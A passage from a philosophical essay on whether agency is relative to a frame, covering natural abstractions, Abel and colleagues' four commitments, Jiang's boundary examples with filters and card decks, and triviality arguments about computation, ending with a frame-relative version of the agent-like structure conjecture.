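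Wentworth accepts that different minds use different abstractions. For example, a tribe near the equator may never need a concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so if two people both have an intuitive concept of snow, their concepts can't differ only slightly. Allowing for differences between minds makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first develops a concept of blue, a supporter can attribute the difference to the cameras, and it is unclear what would count against the hypothesis. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends a weaker view based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins look alike because they faced similar pressures, and minds may likewise share concepts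 if their environments and training are similar enough. This view seems to fit the evidence better, but it would make the best variables depend partly on the observer.

### Natural variables without agents

Even if the hypothesis is entirely true, it identifies good variables, not agents. The temperature of a rock at equilibrium is a natural latent, because measuring any chunk gives the temperature of the whole. So is the rock's position, since the rock moves as one piece. This is a good reason to treat the rock as a single object, though not as an agent, and to reject "the left half of the heater and a lamp in the next street", whose parts have little in common.

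We might find the boundary between an agent and its environment by grouping the parts that reveal the same variable. In the heated room, the switch, the wire and the element would form one group because they reveal whether the heater is on. The air, the furniture and a rock on the floor would form another because they reveal the temperature. This excludes the rock from the thermostat, which the rules about separate parts failed to do. However, it works only if we consider a range of conditions. Once the room settles into a regular cycle, the temperature and the switch change together, so everything in the room reveals both variables and the two groups merge.

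Using natural variables doesn't determine which goal to attribute to a system either. One can still describe the dead thermostat as wanting a cold room, since "the room is cold" is a natural outcome. To rule out that description, one would have to test how the system responds to disturbance or compare the description with "always off".

The hypothesis might apply to the concept of an agent itself. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier introduction to the theory, uses the example of dogs, which share many general properties. A summary of those properties is a natural latent between individual dogs. If agents are a kind of thing in the same sense that dogs are, studying some agents should tell us a lot about the others, including their internal structure. The agent-like structure conjecture makes a similar prediction. But it is far from obvious that people, ant colonies, companies and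 chess programs have as much in common as dogs do.

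## Accepting that agency is relative to a frame

All the constraints considered so far require someone to choose something in advance, such as a list of disturbances, a language, a set of goals or a way of dividing the world into regions. We could keep looking for a constraint that needs no such choice, or we could accept the choice as part of what it means to call something an agent. "The rock is an agent" would then be incomplete, just as "the station is on the left" is incomplete until we know which way the speaker is facing.

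### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues defend this second view. They start from a definition taken largely from Barandiaran and others (2009), in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that nobody can tell whether a system has any of these properties without first making a commitment, so their reference frames consist of four commitments. The table applies the idea to the thermostat in the heated room.

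| Property | What someone must fix first | Two options for the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What is inside and what is outside | The switch alone, or the switch with its sensor and heater |
| Source of action | A reference object, such as a list of causal variables | A list with the temperature on it, or one without, on which the switch seems to move by itself |
| Goal | Which goals are meaningful | Any goal that fits, or only goals that predict better than a simple rule |
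| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | Any change in output, or only a change in the rule |

Their example for the source of action is a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. We could call falling over the wall's action, but it seems better attributed to the ball and its operator, whereas a bird's flapping seems to come from the bird. To show that such verdicts depend on a prior choice, they use Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, which starts from a list of variables. Suppose the wall falls on a parked car. If the list contains only the wall and the car, the wall looks like the source of the damage, and adding the ball corrects this. So the verdict does depend on the list, but some lists are mistaken. This one is mistaken because it leaves out the ball, and stopping the ball would have kept the wall up.

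Abel and colleagues argue that every system with outputs fits some goal, even if it is only the zero reward, so we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. For adaptation, they quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The thermostat is adaptive with respect to the temperature but not with respect to its wiring. They also cite a 2023 theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we treat as meaningful.

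"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" concludes that agency itself depends on a frame, since it consists of the other three properties once someone has chosen a boundary. The paper describes this argument as purely philosophical and presents a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of the claim as natural next steps.

The argument shows that we need a frame to decide whether something is an agent, but not that the answer changes from frame to frame. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, but they all agree that a letter was posted before it arrived. Similarly, a person looking for lunch probably counts as an agent under every frame that anyone would seriously propose, and a rock probably under none.

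Some of the commitments also look more like definitions of words. Astronomers changed the definition of "planet" in 2006 and Pluto stopped being one, but hardly anyone concludes that being a planet is relative to a frame. If everyone agreed that adaptation means changing one's own rule, part of the dependence would disappear in the same way. Abel and colleagues expect that we will still need frames however the debate about definitions turns out. This is convincing for boundaries and variables, which we have to choose for each system even after agreeing on the definition. It is less convincing for goals and adaptation, although Zadeh's remark suggests that "adaptive" needs an object to be complete, as "taller" does.

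### Moving the boundary

In Bohr's example, a stick works like part of a person's arm while she feels her way along a dark corridor, but not when she stops to weigh it in her hand. Abel and colleagues credit their co-author Anna Harutyunyan with observing, in her 2020 essay "What is an agent?", that we could plausibly include the stick in the agent or leave it out. But there is an agent inside either boundary, so the example shows only that we can choose *which* agent to talk about.

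Jiang provides the mathematical evidence. Suppose a computer game shows screen A or screen B, equally often. The only possible move earns one point on screen A and nothing on screen B. A filter blurs the image before it reaches a learning program, so that the two screens look identical. If the filter counts as part of the agent, the environment contains two situations, worth 1 and 0. If it counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation, worth 0.5 on average.

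Suppose the program estimates that every situation is worth 0.5. This estimate is wrong by 0.5 on each screen if the filter is part of the agent, but exactly right if the filter is part of the environment. In a one-step game like this, that gap is the Bellman error, which in general compares the estimated value of a situation with the expected reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. The program averages 0.5 in both cases, but a standard form of analysis then guarantees an average score of at least 0.5 with the filter outside the agent and only −0.5 with it inside. The second guarantee is useless because no score can be below zero.

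The best policy can change too. This version of Jiang's example uses cards:

1. The program chooses one of two decks. In the first, 90 per cent of the cards are red, and in the second, 60 per cent are. The rest are black.
2. The screen shows a card from the chosen deck.
3. A filter removes the colour from the image.
4. The program guesses the colour and gets a point if it is right.

If the filter is part of the agent, the environment displays the colour, and the best policy is to name the colour on the screen. This policy scores 1 every time, whichever deck it chooses. If the filter is part of the environment, the best policy is to choose the first deck and always guess red, which averages 0.9. Jiang uses his own example to warn against training programs by imitation, because a program that can't see colours would learn nothing useful about decks by copying an expert that can.

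A program that always chooses the first deck and guesses red averages 0.9 wherever we draw the boundary, and Jiang notes that no fixed policy's average depends on the boundary. But the boundary does matter if we score how well the program pursues its goal, from 0 for random play to 1 for the best possible play. Random guessing averages 0.5. With the filter inside the agent, the best possible average is 1, so the program scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. With the filter outside, the best possible average is 0.9, so the program scores 1.

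More data won't always tell us which description is right. Jiang proves that no method can reliably determine from a finite sample whether an estimate like 0.5 is correct. If no screen ever appears twice, rewards that depend on the details of each screen look exactly like coin tosses. Restarting the game from the same situation would help, but what counts as the same situation also depends on the boundary. The same thing will happen again if we restore the computer's whole memory, including its random number generator, but might not if we only repeat the visible moves.

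These results strongly support the claim that values, errors and best policies are relative to a boundary. They are weaker evidence that agency itself is relative to one. In each example, moving the filter changes how we evaluate the program, but it doesn't turn an agent into a non-agent.

### Several carvings, but not all of them

It is easy to confuse three claims about carvings:

- **Several carvings are acceptable.** A company and its departments may all be agents, and neither description is the only correct one.
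- **Every carving is acceptable.** The rock's "heater" is as good a variable as the temperature.
- **A fixed carving has a definite answer.** Once we have chosen the boundary, variables and other commitments, whether the system counts as an agent is a matter of fact.

The argument that everything is an agent works only if every carving is acceptable. That doesn't follow from the other two claims, that no carving is uniquely correct and that each gives a definite answer. A state could have thousands of fair electoral maps, and there is a fact about who would win under any map, but some maps are still unfair.

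The heated room is a counterexample. Suppose we accept a boundary around the switch alone and another around the switch, sensor and heater, but reject one around the left half of the heater and a lamp in the next street. For each of the three, there is a fact about whether the thing inside keeps the room near 20 degrees in response to draughts. So several boundaries are acceptable and the question has a definite answer for every boundary, but not every boundary is acceptable.

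Although Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary", their claims about boundaries and causal variables concern "plausible" choices. They also ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, which would be pointless if all frames were equally good. Their argument supports only the claim that several frames are acceptable, so it doesn't show that a rock is as much an agent as a thermostat.

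In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) presents a formal model with a similar outlook, in which some descriptions are errors. He measures a system's control over its surroundings by its "empowerment", the largest amount of information that its choice of actions can carry about what happens later. A reliable choice between two different outcomes gives one bit. He considers a system that follows a timetable set from outside. The system appears to have one bit of control if we model the timetable as its own choice, but none if we model the timetable as part of the surroundings. Tsiokos regards the first model as wrong, not as another valid frame. The modeller still has other choices, including which outcomes to look at and how far ahead. One feature of his simulated world gave no extra control over a single step but did over two or more. The simulated world is small, and Tsiokos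 says that it establishes nothing about goals or real organisms.

Philosophers have taken similar positions on whether a rock runs every program. Chalmers accepts several ways of dividing up a system and lets observers choose among its computations, but he rejects other divisions and denies that a wall runs the word processor WordStar.

Curtis-Trudel is more permissive. In *Computation in Context*, he grants that a rock runs every program under some labelling, but argues that this is harmless. He compares it to an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, in which the same pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting trivial, because it is normally clear from the conversation what we are counting. Similarly, Curtis-Trudel treats running a program as a relation between a system, a program and a labelling scheme. For example, a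 circuit might output 5 volts if both of its inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes "and" if 5 volts means "true". If 5 volts means "false", it computes "or", because the output is then false only when both inputs are.

He argues that in practice there are good reasons to prefer some schemes over others. Engineers group a chip's voltages into the two stable ranges they designed it to have, and neuroscientists group brain states by features such as how often neurons fire. A rock has no neurons, so it computes nothing under a scheme suited to brains. He admits that scientists who use different schemes may sometimes talk past each other, and doubts that they can avoid this completely.

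Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, also keeps the permissive account of running a program, but denies that running the right program is enough for having a mind. If someone objects that a bucket of water runs the same program as a brain, he thinks we can agree and ask why it matters, since the bucket does nothing that needs a cognitive explanation. In his view, how we label a system should depend on what we are trying to explain. A clockwork clock could be described as a timekeeper, a thermometer (its molecules move faster when the air is warm) or a doorstop. To explain how a vending machine works, we require the inputs to be real coins, the outputs to be real cans of Coke, and the steps between them to match the machine's actual mechanism. He thinks these requirements only pick out the descriptions that are useful for a given project, and don't reveal which systems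 "really" compute.

Schweizer's approach transfers to agents only in part. He can separate running a program from having a mind because a mind requires many abilities that the bucket lacks. Fitting the definition of an agent and being one don't differ in an equally obvious way. But a system can fit the definition without our learning what we hoped to learn by applying it. If someone insists that the rock is a thermostat under the labels for one day on the hillside, we can agree and point out that this gives us no reason to expect it to warm anything.

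### Frames and the people who choose them

Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames, by favouring those with the most predictive or explanatory power. The worry is that agency would then depend on what observers care about and how much they can compute. Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so not an objective feature of anything. The debate about computation includes a similar complaint. According to Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Frances Egan apparently finds views like those of Schweizer and Curtis-Trudel not realist enough.

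As it stands, Kagan and colleagues' objection is hasty. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but its speed relative to the road is still an objective fact. If agency is relative to a frame in the same way, anyone who adopts a given frame can check whether a system is an agent in it, even if they would have preferred a different frame. Kagan and colleagues' own classification also depends on whether we count a device's sensitivity as part of its state or its rule, so it has the same problem.

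The worry is partly right about interests. A heating engineer may be interested in the thermostat and her accountant in the company that owns the building, so they will choose different boundaries. Their interests determine which question they ask, but not its answer. It would be more troubling if people could choose a question to get the answer they want. A company accused of fraud might prefer a frame in which only its departments are agents, so that no single agent planned the fraud. The remedy is to agree on the frame before anyone knows what verdict it will give, or to report verdicts under several reasonable frames.

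Computing power is a harder problem. Dennett imagines a chess computer built in the Game of Life. Predicting just one of its moves cell by cell would take more than a billion billion updates. An observer who can do only a billion has to predict the move by working out which moves are good, while one with vastly more power can simulate the cells instead. If an agent is whatever we find it useful to describe by its goals, the same machine seems to be an agent for the first observer but not for the second.

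Dennett replies that the pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it. We can make this more precise by including the computing budget in the frame. "With a billion steps, the goal-based description predicts this machine's moves better than a cell-by-cell calculation" is true or false for everyone, including an observer with more steps available. Schweizer, who denies that there is any deep fact about which systems compute, likewise treats predictive success as objective. This answers the charge of subjectivity, but somebody still has to choose the budget. Including it also doesn't explain why agency should have anything to do with budgets, since a mouse's ability to find cheese doesn't depend on its observer's computing power.

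Realists would prefer the system itself to supply the frame. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) bases agency on how living things maintain themselves. A system is autonomous if it rebuilds from within the structures that keep it going. It is goal-directed if it maintains itself in ways that favour its survival, and it is an agent if it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what will happen. On this account, nobody has to invent the boundary or the goal, since a cell, unlike a rock, makes its own membrane. But the theory ties these processes to particular timescales, which researchers have to state, so researchers still supply part of the frame. A thermostat presumably wouldn't count as an agent, because it doesn't replace its worn parts, and neither would most chess programs. The account is reasonable for organisms but seems too narrow for a general theory of things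 that pursue goals.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also prefers a realist approach to the intentional stance. It attributes the start of an action to the agent's own laws, which apply at a coarser level of description than physics. But it deliberately leaves aside how a system determines its own boundary, and someone who doubts that there is one correct boundary could also doubt that there is one correct coarser level.

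Another option, suggested in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, is to stop sorting systems into those that compute and those that don't, and to study the role that the idea of computation plays in science. The same approach might suit a biologist who finds it helpful to describe an ant colony as an agent. But it wouldn't help anyone who wants to test the agent-like structure conjecture, because the conjecture is about every system that behaves like an agent.

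### A frame-relative version of the conjecture

If agency is relative to a frame, then the conjecture has to mention frames too. One possible version goes like this:

1. Before examining any system, choose a class of frames. Each frame specifies a boundary, variables, goals, a list of disturbances, and what counts as a world-model, a planner and a representation of goals.
2. Choose a probability distribution over systems, such as one that favours short programs.
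3. For every frame *F* in the class, a system that steers robustly under *F* probably has agent-like structure under *F*. The probability approaches 1 as the steering becomes more demanding.

In symbols, the claim is that *P*(structure under *F* | robust steering under *F*) is close to 1 for every *F* in the class. The rock's labels are no longer a counterexample, because nobody would have put them in the class in advance. If the disturbances are varied enough to defeat a simple rule, an ordinary thermostat isn't a counterexample either.

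We have to use the same frame when we test a system's behaviour and when we look for structure inside it. Suppose a navigation app on a phone finds good routes by getting the expected travel time for each road from a distant server. The server has a detailed map and the phone has none. If we test the phone's behaviour but look for structure in the phone and the server together, we will find a world-model that the phone doesn't contain.

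Using one boundary throughout raises a different problem, an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. If we draw the boundary around the phone, the server is part of the environment, and the phone reaches its destinations without a world-model of its own. But this is a counterexample only if the list of disturbances excludes server failures. If the server sometimes fails or gives wrong answers, the phone gets lost, and its steering is no longer robust. If we draw the boundary around both, the map is inside and the conjecture holds for this system, at least as far as the world-model is concerned. So when we move a boundary, we also have to change the list of disturbances to include failures of the things the system now relies on from outside. We can't include every such failure, because people can't cope without oxygen and we still consider them agents.

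This version is weaker than the original because it doesn't imply that a system is or isn't an agent inside regardless of the frame. A company might contain a planner when we treat the whole company as one system, while its sales department, framed separately, follows fixed rules. An AI model might lack a lasting representation of its goals when we consider it alone but have one when we include the notes it saves between tasks. Anyone who used the conjecture to judge how dangerous the model was would have to say whether they had tested it with or without those notes.

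The frame-relative version of the conjecture could still be false. A species that adapts by natural selection might steer robustly under a sensible frame but have no planner under that frame. The same might be true of an agent that never stores its beliefs separately from its plans. These are the counterexamples worth arguing about, and relabelling a rock doesn't produce them. The conjecture might also hold for some classes of frames, such as those that limit memory and computing time, and fail for others. If it held for every class that people found reasonable, it would matter much less that nobody could say which frame was correct.
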